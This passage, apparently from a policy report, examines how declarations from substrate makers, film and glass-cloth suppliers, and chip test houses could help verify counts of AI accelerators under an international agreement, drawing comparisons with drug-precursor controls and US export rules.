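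This version may soon be used in a large share of the world's accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* mentions reports that Google has reserved enough Intel capacity to package more than three million TPUs in 2028. It also gives a Fubon Research forecast of 12.4 million Nvidia data-center GPUs that year. If both figures hold, an agreement that counted only interposers would miss TPUs equal in number to about a quarter of Nvidia's output.

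Counting bridges would be a poor replacement, since each package contains several and the number depends on the design. Counting substrates still works because each EMIB package has one, though the count becomes a little noisier. CoWoS adds the substrate last, so a unit that fails early never uses one, whereas EMIB attaches the dies directly to the substrate, and a failure at that step ruins it. TrendForce's article reports package yields of nearly 90 percent for EMIB-T. At exactly 90 percent, three million good TPUs would need about 3.33 million substrates and leave some 330,000 rejects, each of which inspectors would want to be able to see.

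### How a substrate takes shape, and who makes it

A substrate maker starts with the core, a stiff sheet of resin reinforced with glass fibre and clad in copper. Workers drill holes through it and plate them with copper to connect the two faces. They laminate insulating film onto each side, drill tiny holes in the film with a laser, clean out the residue, and use light and chemicals to lay down a pattern of copper wires. They repeat these steps until the substrate has all its layers. The finest wires on current products are about 9 micrometres wide, with gaps of 12 micrometres between them, according to van Eisden and colleagues. Manufacturers do all of this on large panels, which they cut into individual substrates.

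Engineers describe a substrate's wiring layers with three numbers. Blackwell's substrate is a 7-2-7, with seven layers above the core, two on the core and seven below, for a total of sixteen. A fault in any layer can ruin the whole piece, so makers scrap many AI-grade substrates during production. The most useful figure for a declaration is the number of good substrates that leave the factory, because the packaging plant can count the same pieces when they arrive.

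These substrates come from a short list of companies. The four in the table have the clearest links to current AI accelerators.

| Maker | Home country | Plants named for AI work | Known AI business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Japan | Ogaki, Ono and Gama, all in Gifu prefecture | Nvidia GPUs from the 2022 Hopper generation to Rubin |
| Unimicron | Taiwan | KF site in Taiwan | Nvidia, with new capacity from the second quarter of 2027 |
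| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | South Korea | Sejong and Busan | AMD accelerators, and Nvidia under an agreement that starts in 2026 |
| Kinsus | Taiwan | Youth campus in Taoyuan | Nvidia, with dedicated capacity to grow more than 3.5 times by late 2028 |

Shinko in Japan, Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan and AT&S in Austria also make high-end substrates, but it is less clear how much of their output goes into accelerators. Even Kinsus, which now has a dedicated Nvidia line, expected AI to bring in only 10 to 15 percent of its revenue by the end of the year, up from 5 to 10 percent, according to t.media.

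Plants vary in how far they specialise. Ibiden has raised the share of AI-server substrates at its Ogaki plant to as much as 85 percent, and every line at its Ono plant, which opened in October 2025, makes substrates for AI servers and networking (김, 2026, *업계 1위 일본이 움직였다…반도체 전쟁의 새 승부처 '꿈틀'*, in Korean). Ibiden plans to start volume production at Gama in 2027 or later. An inspector could track almost all the output of a plant like Ono, but accelerator parts would be a minority at a plant that also makes substrates for personal computers.

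### Ibiden's share is falling

In 2023, a declaration from Ibiden alone would have covered most AI-server substrates. *AI Server Build-up Substrate Industry Market Share and Trend* (SEMIVISION, 2024) put Ibiden's share at 85 percent that year and Unimicron's at 10 percent, and forecast that Ibiden's would fall to 55 percent by 2026.

The forecast looks about right, though the evidence is thin. Mochizuki and Furukawa reported that all of Nvidia's AI chips still used Ibiden substrates at the end of 2024. In February 2026 김 still described Ibiden as Nvidia's exclusive supplier, but by then Samsung Electro-Mechanics was making substrates for AMD's MI300 and MI400 and had Google and Amazon as customers. In October Nvidia announced that it was adding Samsung Electro-Mechanics as a substrate supplier. A month later *Nvidia Supplier Ibiden Bets $12.5 Billion on AI Chip Substrates* (Faisal 2026),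 relaying a Nikkei report, described Ibiden as "believed to hold more than half" of the market for high-performance substrates in AI servers and data centers. That is consistent with a share of 55 percent, but also with one of 70 percent.

Ibiden's own plans point further down. The company expects demand to reach 3.5 times its present level by fiscal 2030 but its own capacity only to double, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *高階載板供不應求！日廠Ibiden宣布擴產計畫 可多達四座廠 股價飆10%*. If its share is now 55 percent and other makers fill the gap, it would drop to about 31 percent:

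*55% × 2 / 3.5 = 31%*

The number of substrate makers that would have to report is still small, perhaps seven or eight. The change matters more for whether their figures are independent of the packagers'. When Ibiden supplied almost everything, nearly every substrate for a TSMC package crossed a border. Unimicron and Kinsus are Taiwanese companies, and their new Nvidia capacity is in Taiwan, as are the main packaging lines of TSMC and SPIL. For those deliveries, one government could in principle influence both the substrate maker's declaration and the packager's.

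Ownership raises a similar problem in South Korea. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds Samsung Electro-Mechanics to substrate supply chain* (2026) describes Samsung Electro-Mechanics as the components unit of Samsung Electronics. Samsung Electronics also makes HBM and packages chips. Substrates shipped from Sejong to TSMC therefore provide an independent count, but a count of those shipped to a Samsung packaging line is only nominally independent.

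Nvidia has given Ibiden a multibillion-dollar advance to expand Ono and has a capacity reservation agreement with Unimicron. This does not give Nvidia control of either company, but both have a strong reason to keep their largest customer happy. They probably also work from Nvidia's production forecasts, so a code for copied figures, like the IAEA's, would help. Inspectors should also ask for delivery addresses, because the company that reserves the substrates may not be the one that receives them.

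### Which substrates should count

Substrate makers also make substrates for chips unrelated to AI, so an agreement has to specify which products they must report. The simplest test would use the substrate's size and number of layers, which anyone can measure. Vardaman's list shows how that would work.

| Package | Size (mm) | Area (mm²) | Build-up | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 55 × 55 | 3,025 | 5-2-5 | 12 |
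| Nvidia H200 | 58 × 55 | 3,190 | 5-2-5 | 12 |
| Intel Ponte Vecchio | 77.5 × 62.5 | 4,844 | 11-2-11 | 24 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 70 × 76 | 5,320 | 7-2-7 | 16 |
| AMD MI300 | 75.4 × 72 | 5,429 | 8-2-8 | 18 |
| AMD programmable chip | 77.5 × 77.5 | 6,006 | 8-2-8 | 18 |

A threshold of 5,000 square millimetres and 16 layers would catch Blackwell and the MI300 but miss the H200, which is still a powerful accelerator, and Ponte Vecchio, a large Intel GPU. It would also catch AMD's FPGA, a chip that customers can rewire for many purposes. Lowering the threshold to 3,000 square millimetres and 12 layers would catch every accelerator in the table.

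It would also bring in many server processors. AMD's EPYC processors for its SP5 socket come in a package of 72 by 75.4 millimetres, the same size as the MI300. Layer count doesn't separate accelerators from server processors either, since 김 describes server substrates in general as having 20 layers or more and at least four times the area of those for personal computers. A size limit works well for excluding personal computers and phones, but not for excluding server processors.

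A test based only on package size could easily bring as many ordinary processors as accelerators into the reports. The research firm Gartner expects companies to ship about 14 million servers in 2026, including 3.7 million AI servers, according to a market report by the Taiwan Printed Circuit Association that I-Connect007 published. That leaves more than 10 million ordinary servers, each with at least one processor, though not all of those processors have packages as large as EPYC's. Fubon projects 8.2 million Nvidia data-center GPUs for 2026.

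Network-switch chips, which direct traffic between servers, are another hard case. The association's report groups them with GPUs and custom AI chips as users of high-end ABF substrates. They usually sit in the same data centers as those chips, and Ibiden makes substrates for both AI servers and networking at its Ono plant. Nvidia's agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics covers substrates for computing and networking, so even a figure for "substrates sold to Nvidia" would overstate the number of accelerators. CPUs would add to the overcount, since the 36 CPUs in a GB200 rack use half as many substrates as its 72 GPUs.

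A better definition of an AI-class substrate could be any package substrate designed for a package that combines logic dies with HBM. Every accelerator in the table has HBM beside its processor dies, while server processors and switch chips usually have none. The programmable chip would still qualify, but its volumes are small enough to make this error tolerable. The definition would miss a few accelerators that keep all their data in memory on the processor die, so an annex would have to name them.

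One drawback of this definition is that a substrate maker can't confirm it by measuring the part. The chip designer would have to declare which part numbers belong to accelerators, and a designer that wanted to hide some could register their substrates as parts for server processors. To make that harder, makers could report shipments of every part number above a low size threshold, such as 3,000 square millimetres, including those for ordinary processors. Inspectors could then sample from that list, and a supposed server part that went to a plant known for HBM packaging would stand out.

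Inspectors could also ask to see the substrate drawings. A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres (26 by 33 millimetres) in one exposure. If the block of contacts on top of a substrate is much larger than that, the dies probably sit on an interposer. An EMIB substrate has patches of finer contacts above each bridge, and the places for the memory stacks should be recognisable. Neither sign proves that the substrate is for an AI chip, because makers of server processors and switch chips have begun to use interposers and bridges too. However, a cheat would have to falsify an engineering drawing that the substrate maker needs to be correct.

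Any numerical threshold will also need regular revision. The A100 has a 55-millimetre substrate, and Vardaman expects Rubin Ultra's to measure 100 by 100 millimetres. Counterpoint Research expects substrates to exceed that size and to have from 20 to more than 40 layers. Server processors are also becoming more important. Ibiden forecasts that demand for their substrates will rise to 2.5 times its 2026 level by 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *載板廠 Ibiden 財報展望驚喜不足股價跌停 大客戶英特爾股價重挫干擾*. In October, Ibiden announced a further investment of 151 billion yen in substrates for AI servers and CPUs, according to Chiang (2026) in *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029*.

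### Designs that could change or remove the part

A treaty might take years to negotiate and then stay in force for decades, while chip packaging changes every few years. A fair objection is that there is little point in basing declarations on a part that may soon disappear. How serious that objection is depends on the design that replaces the part.

Glass is the most discussed change to substrates and probably the least troublesome for declarations. A glass-core substrate has a sheet of glass in place of the resin core, because glass stays flatter when a large package heats up. Manufacturers still build the wiring layers on both sides in much the same way, often with the same film, as van Eisden and colleagues describe. Each package would still need one substrate, which its maker could count as before. The list of declarants could change, because some newcomers are trying to enter the business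 through glass.

Glass substrates have been slow to reach mass production. Absolics, an early entrant, planned mass production for the first half of 2024 and was still going through customer qualification this summer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Glass substrate roadmaps examined*. Samsung Electro-Mechanics has a joint venture that aims for first production in the second half of 2027, and Intel now points to about 2030. Every schedule has slipped so far, and SEMI (2026), the chip equipment and materials industry's association, thinks initial production could begin around 2028. The technical reasons for delay are that glass panels are brittle and that plating copper into deep, narrow holes through them is difficult.

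Glass can also replace the silicon in the interposer. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus showed a prototype in December 2025, according to DIGITIMES. A definition based on function would still cover glass interposers, and only the number of interposers per wafer or panel would need recalculating.

Chip-on-wafer-on-PCB (CoWoP) would seriously weaken the substrate count, because the manufacturer mounts the interposer directly on the circuit board and leaves out the package substrate. The trade press reported in 2025 that Nvidia was considering this design. The nearest equivalent to count would be the board, but one board can carry several accelerators, and many more companies make boards than make high-end substrates. For TSMC's chips, the remaining one-per-chip part would be the interposer, which TSMC usually makes itself, so the independent figure would be lost.

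CoWoP does not look imminent. The board would need contacts and wiring nearly as fine as a substrate's, and those on ordinary server boards are several times coarser. The companies that know Nvidia's plans best are also spending heavily on substrates. Nvidia intends to increase its substrate capacity 2.5 times over three years. Ibiden has approved 171.5 billion yen for a GPU substrate line at Ono that will start operating in the fiscal year beginning April 2030, according to Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026). Companies sometimes misjudge technology, and some of this money may be insurance against shortages, but the spending suggests they don't expect substrates to disappear this decade.

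Drafters should therefore plan for EMIB first, since it removes the interposer within a year or two and leaves the substrate in place. They could apply the reporting duty to whatever part carries the dies and connects them to the circuit board, and require chip designers to notify the verifying body before producing a package with a different construction. Suppliers of a new part must go through long customer qualification before selling it in volume, so the verifying body should have time to add them to the list.

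## Insulating film and glass cloth: few suppliers, many uses

Substrate makers buy nearly all their insulating film from Ajinomoto, and Nittobo makes most of the special glass cloth in their substrate cores. Both companies are Japanese. Declarations from these two companies could cover most of the world's supply of both materials, so it is tempting to require them.

Whether reports from film and cloth suppliers would help depends on two properties of the input: concentration, or how few firms supply it, and specificity, or how much of it goes into AI accelerators rather than other products. Concentration makes declarations easy to collect, but inspectors can use them to count chips only if the input is also specific. HBM has both properties, since three companies make nearly all of it and most of it goes into accelerators. Film and cloth are even more concentrated but much less specific.

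Scher and colleagues and Koopmanschap and Barten base their case for tracking chips mainly on concentrated supply, and by that standard film and glass cloth would easily qualify. The extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines on the MIRI list also have many uses, including making phone chips, but they are huge, so inspectors can find and count them. Film is harder to track because it comes in rolls that a substrate maker uses up within weeks.

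### One food company's film

Ajinomoto, which has sold the flavouring monosodium glutamate since 1909, developed its build-up film (ABF) in the 1990s from its work on amino acids. Chipmakers have used the film in PC and game-console processors since 1999. Each wiring layer above or below a substrate's core uses one sheet.

Tom's Hardware's *The state of ABF substrates in data center silicon in 2026* puts Ajinomoto's share of the insulating film market at about 95 percent and its nearest rival, Sekisui Chemical, in the low single digits. Palliser Capital's *Ajinomoto Value Enhancement Plan* (2026) claims close to 100 percent for high-end AI data-center chips. Palliser is an activist investor that owns Ajinomoto shares and was campaigning for higher film prices, so it had a reason to stress the monopoly.

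Ajinomoto has plants in Kawasaki and Gunma and plans to open a third, in Gifu prefecture, in 2032, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). The company makes the resin varnish itself and leaves the other production steps to contractors (Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026)). Inspectors verifying its output would therefore also have to visit the contractors.

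China is trying to replace Ajinomoto's film with its own. It makes less than 5 percent of what it needs, but three Chinese films are going through customer qualification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts critical chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*. The most advanced comes from Huazheng New Material, whose first line can make 3 million square metres a year, about an eighth of Ajinomoto's output. A second line is due to double that capacity at the end of 2026. Qualification takes one to three years of heat, damp and electrical tests, and no Chinese film yet matches the films used in substrates with the most layers.

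But Chinese accelerators may not need the best film. Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly depends less on substrates with many layers, and Huazheng's film has reportedly passed reliability tests in Ascend systems. A declaration from Ajinomoto could therefore miss some of the accelerators that inspectors would most want to count.

### Nittobo's glass cloth

T-glass is a cloth woven from glass fibre that expands very little when heated. In the core of a substrate, it keeps a large package flat as the chip warms up and cools down. Manufacturers melt silica-rich glass at 1,600 to 1,700°C, spin it into yarn and weave it into very thin cloth. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) puts Nittobo's share of T-glass at about 90 percent. Taiwan Glass, Grace Fabric and several Chinese firms have tried to make comparable cloth, but too much of their output is defective, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages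 of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*.

The cloth is one sale further from the chip than the film. Laminate makers, such as Resonac and Mitsubishi Gas Chemical, press it into copper-clad sheets and sell these to the substrate makers. Nittobo could report how much cloth each laminate maker bought, but not which substrate maker received it.

By 2027, Nan Ya Plastics should weave about 20 percent of Nittobo's cloth. It is the parent company of the substrate maker Nan Ya PCB, so the group would supply part of the cloth figure that was meant to check one of its own firms.

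T-glass also has uses beyond accelerators. Manufacturers put it in CPU packages, and demand for an ultra-thin version for smartphone memory is rising sharply.

### What the 2026 shortages show

The shortage of glass cloth is good evidence that it is hard to replace. Prices rose 20 to 30 percent, and delivery times for copper-clad laminates went from 8 to 10 weeks to more than 20. An analyst at the research firm Yole told Tom's Hardware that Nvidia had gone directly to a materials supplier for the first time to secure its share. Google and Amazon are competing for the same cloth, according to TrendForce. Nittobo is spending 15 billion yen to expand capacity at its Fukushima site by up to three times, but the new supply won't arrive until 2027. If Nvidia, Google and Amazon can't find another source, a covert substrate plant would struggle to find one too.

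The evidence for film is more mixed. In May, Ajinomoto told substrate makers that it would raise prices by about 30 percent from the third quarter. Taiwanese makers called this reasonable given strong demand (自由財經's *Palliser點火成功？*). But the increase adds only 3 to 6 percent to the price of an AI substrate, according to Mujtaba's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%*, so buyers had little reason to look for another supplier. The report of a 30 percent cut in supplies to mainland China relies on unnamed sources. Goldman Sachs forecasts that the supply of finished substrates, not film, will fall 42 percent short of demand in 2028. The years needed for qualification are probably better evidence that film is hard to replace.

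An input that is hard to replace gives governments leverage, because they could withhold it from a state that broke an agreement. Scher and Thiergart propose shared export controls on AI chips and their major components. Such controls would require a licence for each sale, but not an estimate of how many chips the material could make.

### From square metres to chips

A growing share of insulating film goes into AI hardware. Servers and networking took 70 percent of Ajinomoto's film in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, up from 40 percent in fiscal 2017. Palliser estimates that AI servers alone will account for 55 percent of film sales in fiscal 2027, up from 20 percent in fiscal 2024. The rest goes into PCs, ordinary servers and other products. The film can also be used in dense circuit boards that are not chip packages, according to Cadence's *Why Ajinomoto Build-Up Film (ABF) is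 Used in IC Packaging*.

Even if every roll went into accelerators, inspectors would still have to convert area into packages. They could estimate the film behind one good substrate as:

*film per package = package area × number of film layers ÷ yield*

Yield is the share of substrates that pass the substrate maker's inspection. The table shows how many packages 100,000 square metres of film would cover if nothing were scrapped. The sizes and layer counts come from Palliser. Rubin Ultra is a future design.

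| Package | Size (mm) | Layers | Film per package | Packages from 100,000 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PC processor | 42.5 × 37.5 | 10 | 0.016 m² | 6.3 million |
| Nvidia Hopper | 55 × 55 | 12 | 0.036 m² | 2.8 million |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 80 × 75 | 14 | 0.084 m² | 1.2 million |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 155 × 75 | 18 | 0.209 m² | 480,000 |

The same declared area could supply 480,000 Rubin Ultras or 6.3 million PC processors. Even if inspectors knew that all of it went into Nvidia accelerators, the possible number of chips would still vary almost sixfold. Scrap widens the range further, since Palliser puts the yield of large substrates with many layers at about 80 percent, which lowers the Blackwell figure to about 950,000. At an illustrative yield of 60 percent, it would be about 710,000.

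The inputs are also uncertain. Palliser's count of 12 layers for Hopper appears to include the two on the core, which need no film. Counting only ten would raise the Hopper figure to 3.3 million. Vardaman projected a substrate of 100 by 100 millimetres for Rubin Ultra, which would raise its figure from 480,000 to about 560,000.

An estimate based on Ajinomoto's total output is even worse. The company made roughly 2 million square metres of film a month in the second quarter of 2026, or 24 million a year at that rate. Palliser expects AI servers to account for 45 percent of film sales in fiscal 2026. If the same share applied to area, AI servers would use 10.8 million square metres a year, enough for about 100 million Blackwell packages at an 80 percent yield. But Fubon forecasts 8.2 million Nvidia data-center GPUs for 2026.

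This twelvefold gap probably has several causes. AI servers also contain CPUs, switch chips and other companies' accelerators. High-end film probably costs more per square metre, so its share of sales would be larger than its share of area. Substrate makers trim film from the edges of their panels, and the output figure may be wrong. But an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten even if everyone reports honestly is useless for finding a few hundred thousand missing accelerators.

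### Looking for an unknown buyer

Film suppliers could help in a different way, by reporting how much of each grade they sold to each customer. This would be little extra work for Ajinomoto, which must already have these figures because it develops film for individual customers and works with both substrate makers and the end users of their products. Palliser names the GL family of grades as the standard for substrates for AI GPUs and custom AI chips, so inspectors could concentrate on those grades.

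Inspectors would compare the film makers' customer lists with the list of declared substrate makers. A large buyer missing from the declared list might be an undeclared substrate plant. A parts balance at the packaging stage cannot detect such a plant if it supplies only undeclared packaging plants, which is the best argument for involving the film makers.

The signal would be weak, though. A covert plant making a million Blackwell substrates a year would need about 105,000 square metres of film, less than half a percent of Ajinomoto's output. If it bought the film openly, its name would stand out. Buying through a declared substrate maker would be safer. Suppose the declared maker bought 2.4 million square metres a year, a tenth of Ajinomoto's output, and passed on 105,000. It could account for the missing film by reporting a yield of 76.5 percent instead of its true 80 percent. Yields change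 with every new design, so inspectors would have to examine the maker's scrap to detect the false figure.

A state could also buy film before an agreement took effect. Palliser estimates that the film in a Blackwell GPU costs less than 0.1 percent of the GPU's price of 30,000 to 40,000 dollars, so enough film for 100,000 GPUs would cost less than 4 million dollars. The film is a partly cured resin with a limited storage life, so the stock would need regular replacement, though glass cloth should keep longer.

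Ajinomoto also can't see what its customers do with the film. It may know that a production line uses a grade meant for AI packages, but not how many good substrates the line produces or where they go. When a customer's purchases jump, the cause could be a new server processor, a drop in yield or a larger safety stock. Nittobo knows even less, since it sells mainly to laminate makers.

### How drug control handles bulk chemicals

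Drug control has a similar problem. Heroin producers need acetic anhydride and cocaine producers use potassium permanganate, but both chemicals have large lawful markets. INCB (2022), a report by the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug treaties, notes that most such precursors also go into everyday products.

Through the board's PEN Online system, an exporting country notifies the importing country of a planned shipment of precursors. The importing country can then check whether the buyer is genuine. In 2024, the system covered nearly 28,000 shipments, totalling 32,000 tons and 5 billion litres, according to INCB.

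The rules also depend on how specific a chemical is to drug-making. The American DEA regulates any quantity of PMK glycidate, which illicit laboratories turn into MDMA. For acetone, a common solvent, its threshold is 150 kilograms for domestic sales and 1,500 for imports and exports. British rules put acetic anhydride in Category 2A and acetone in the looser Category 3 (Home Office, 2026). A proposal from the European Commission (2025) would put both in Category 2, so regulators do not fully agree on how to rank them.

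Officials using PEN Online ask whether a buyer has a plausible use for the quantity ordered, which is also the most useful question to ask about insulating film. They don't try to calculate how much cocaine a tanker of acetone could produce. The INCB believes that PEN Online and its other tools have helped contain diversion from international trade, though it is judging its own tools. Importing countries have opened only 85 percent of the roughly 500,000 notifications sent since 2006, leaving about 75,000 unopened.

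Film would be much easier to handle than chemicals, because it has one dominant supplier and a limited number of buyers. The board also has a voluntary version, PEN Online Light, for chemicals outside the treaty's controls (INCB's *Supporting Governments' efforts to prevent chemicals and equipment from being diverted*). That version could be a model for the lighter duties discussed in "Where the line could be drawn".

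The comparison is weaker because the importing government may itself be cheating. Drug traffickers usually try to deceive the importing government, which has its own reasons to catch them. Under an AI agreement, that government might own the secret substrate plant, and it would then confirm that the buyer was genuine. Notices about film would therefore have to go to the verifying body as well, and its inspectors would need the right to visit the buyer. Export notices would also miss film that stays in one country, such as film that Huazheng sells to a Chinese substrate maker.

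## Final test: where each chip is counted and identified

Film and cloth suppliers never handle a chip, but a test house powers up finished accelerators one at a time, because that is the only way to find out whether they work, and it logs each one separately. Of all the outer-edge firms, testers come closest to having the count that an inventory of AI chips needs. The value of that count depends on who owns the test floor and whether chips have to pass through it.

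### Four rounds of testing

King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) is a Taiwanese company that tests chips for other firms. According to KYEC (2026), its new plant in Singapore can do every kind of test an accelerator normally goes through: wafer probe, final test, burn-in and system-level test.

Wafer probe tests the dies before a saw cuts the wafer apart. A machine lowers a card of fine needles onto a die, supplies power, sends in patterns of ones and zeros, and compares the output with the correct answer. The results go into a wafer map, a grid that gives each die a code for "good" or for the way it failed. Machines at the packaging plant use the map to pick out the good dies. A die that passes can still fail later, because the needles can't carry an accelerator's full current and the die has no HBM attached yet.

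Final test comes after packaging. The tester runs the logic at speed, checks the connections to the memory and measures power use, and each package that passes gets a grade. Designers put spare blocks into large dies so they can switch off faulty ones. The full H100 die has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells one version with 132 of them working and another with 114. A test log distinguishes the two versions, but a count of substrates probably wouldn't.

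In burn-in, the chip runs hot and at a raised voltage for hours, so that weak chips fail in the factory rather than in a data center. System-level test puts the package on a board similar to a server's, starts its software and runs realistic work on it. This catches faults that the stored patterns miss.

| Stage | When | What the log holds for each unit | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
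| Wafer probe | Before the dies are cut apart | Wafer number, position, pass or failure code | Good dies per wafer |
| Final test | After packaging | Identifier, pass or fail, grade | Working accelerators, by grade |
| Burn-in | Between other tests | Time under stress, failures | Chips lost to early failure |
| System-level test | Usually last | Identifier as software reads it, pass or fail | That the chip runs in a real system |

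Manufacturers don't always use all four. They may shorten burn-in or drop it once a product has proved reliable.

### From a test log to a declaration

Many testers store results in a common file format, STDF, which the equipment maker Teradyne developed. An STDF file has one record for each part, with its identifier and result code, and a summary of how many parts were tested, passed and retested. A test house could produce most of a quarterly declaration from files it already keeps.

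Operators often retest a failed chip, because a dirty contact can make a good chip fail. A test house that received 1,000,000 accelerators might therefore log 1,060,000 tests, and inspectors who counted tests would overcount the accelerators by 60,000. Counting distinct identifiers avoids this error.

Test logs give a much more precise chip count than estimates based on equipment, because test times change with every product. A test floor with 200 sockets, each running 2,000 hours a quarter, can test 2.4 million chips if each takes ten minutes, but only 1.2 million if each takes twenty. Nvidia expects its total test capacity to double between 2026 and 2027, according to UDN's *NVIDIA攜手京元電！矽品及欣興等夥伴擴大產能 加速AI基礎設施建設*, but chip output may not double, because packages with more dies are harder to test and some of the new capacity may go into longer tests.

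Suppose the invented packaging plant from the earlier sections sent all 1,000,000 of its declared finished accelerators to an independent test house, which declared 950,000 passes, 40,000 rejects and 10,000 still waiting. The two declarations would agree. If the plant had sent 1,000,000 but declared only 970,000, the test house's total would be 30,000 higher than the plant's. The substrate balance missed a discrepancy of that size because its scrap and stock figures were too uncertain, but the log would reveal it because both firms count whole packages.

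A plant that diverted the 30,000 before they reached the test house would escape this check, because both firms would report 970,000. Only the substrate count would show the shortfall. The two cross-checks cover different diversion routes, which is a reason to want both.

Rejects at a test house, like scrap elsewhere in production, could be overstated to hide diverted chips. A dishonest test house could declare 70,000 rejects instead of 40,000 and ship the extra 30,000 as working chips. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to examine six of the claimed rejects for a 90 percent chance of finding one that is missing or a dummy. If the test house hid only 1,000 chips among 41,000 claimed rejects, inspectors would need to examine 95 for the same chance. They may have to rely on printed codes and X-rays, because a dead chip may not respond when they try to read its identifier.

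A chip rejected for falling short of the lowest grade Nvidia sells may still have most of a good chip's computing power, and a government short of accelerators would want it. An agreement should therefore count rejects as chips until an inspector has seen them destroyed.

### The number inside the chip

Most large chips contain fuses, tiny links that a tester can permanently change with a pulse of current. Manufacturers use some of them to store an identifier, often called an electronic chip ID. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer, and the tester usually writes it at wafer probe. Engineers use it to trace a failed chip to its wafer.

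The identifier is useful to inspectors because it is fused into the silicon. A smuggler can move a label to a dummy server but cannot move a fused number to another die. At final test, the tester can read the numbers of the dies in a package and record them next to the package's serial number. For a B200, one entry would link two die numbers to one accelerator, connecting the fab's list of dies to the server assembler's list of accelerators. A packaging plant can keep the same record, but it would be vouching for its own output.

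Nvidia's H100 and later data-center GPUs each contain a private cryptographic key, for which Nvidia issues a certificate. An inspector's software can send the chip a random number and check the signature it returns. A counterfeit without the key can't produce a valid signature. Scher and Thiergart would prefer something close to this, an identity based on a stored secret, to basic serial numbers.

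The designer remains a weak point, because it writes the test program, decides what goes into the fuses and issues the certificates. A designer working with a cheating government could give two chips the same identifier, declare one and hide the other. Inspectors would notice only if they found both chips. Identifiers therefore protect better against a dishonest packager, carrier or server assembler than against a dishonest designer.

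### Who tests AI accelerators

The Washington Examiner's *Major Taiwan-based chip supplier to Nvidia announces plans* (2026) describes KYEC as the world's largest specialist chip tester and a major supplier to Nvidia. Nvidia lists KYEC among its chip partners in Taiwan, along with TSMC, SPIL and Kinsus.

KYEC is expanding quickly outside Taiwan. Its 100 million Singapore dollar plant in Singapore began operating on 22 May 2026 and will test chips for cars and consumer electronics as well as AI. In July KYEC announced a plant in the United States costing up to 1.4 billion US dollars. In October Nvidia agreed to pay KYEC 1.1 billion US dollars in advance to reserve capacity there, with volume production planned for April 2027. UDN's *京元電攜手輝達 法人估今年 EPS 上看8.4元* reports that the agreement supports AeternZ, KYEC's wholly owned American subsidiary, and that the companies have not disclosed how much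 capacity Nvidia reserved. Testing in three jurisdictions would help inspectors, because a package that crosses a border between packaging and test also leaves customs records.

The other big testers also package chips. ASE and Amkor sell both services, often in one "turnkey" contract. NVIDIA chose Amkor and SPIL for both packaging and testing in Arizona. Amkor's $1.5 billion agreement with NVIDIA, signed in July 2026, also covers both, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (2026). TSMC, Samsung and Intel have their own test lines.

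| Tester | Also packages accelerators? | What its test count is worth as a cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| KYEC | Not its main business | Independent of the packager |
| ASE, including SPIL | Yes | Independent only for chips packaged elsewhere |
| Amkor | Yes | Independent only for chips packaged elsewhere |
| TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Yes | Same company as the packager |

Of the three outside testers with known Nvidia projects, two also package chips. Companies don't publish how they divide their testing, so it is hard to say what share of accelerators goes through a tester that did not package them. The share may be large now, since TSMC packages most of Nvidia's GPUs and KYEC tests many of them. Turnkey contracts, in which one company does both packaging and testing, would reduce it. An agreement could offset this by requiring an outside company to retest a random sample of the chips each packager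 has tested itself.

KYEC is independent of the packagers, but its advance from Nvidia raises the same doubt as Ibiden's does. A false declaration that suited Nvidia would be hard to detect from KYEC's figures alone.

The United States sets a stricter standard of independence for laboratories that test certain chips bound for China. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications to sell China the Nvidia H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an outside laboratory in the United States to check every shipment before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country, own no stake in any party to the sale and earn nothing from it except its fee. KYEC's foreign headquarters alone would disqualify it, and an advance from Nvidia appears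 to conflict with the agency's demand that laboratories "must be free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers".

The laboratory checks that the chips perform as the exporter stated, including their processing performance and memory bandwidth. It may test a sample of its own choosing from each batch, so its certificate confirms the type of chip in the shipment but not the number. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that chips are also sent through an American laboratory so that the United States can collect a 25 percent tariff. There is little experience with this testing so far. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 14 July that H200 exports to China had been minimal, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported.

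### The American rule of January 2025

The closest working precedent for a duty on packagers and testers is the foundry due diligence rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) published in January 2025. BIS wanted to stop customers from ordering AI chips from a fab under a false description. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that fabs had found it hard to tell when a customer was understating a design's performance. BIS noted that contracts can forbid a fab from analysing the customer's design file, and that the file may not be enough to determine the chip's performance anyway.

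BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a fab or an OSAT wants to export an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it is a controlled chip for data centers. "Advanced" means made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in all recent processes. This covers phone processors as well, so the rule gives companies three ways to overcome the presumption:

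- A trusted designer provides a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip is below the performance limits. BIS listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet. It also accepts "authorized" designers, which have not yet been vetted but have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent in China or another country on an American list of arms-embargoed destinations, and agree to supply information for reports.
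- The fab packages the chip itself, outside those destinations, and attests to its transistor count.
- An approved OSAT packages the chip and attests to the count.

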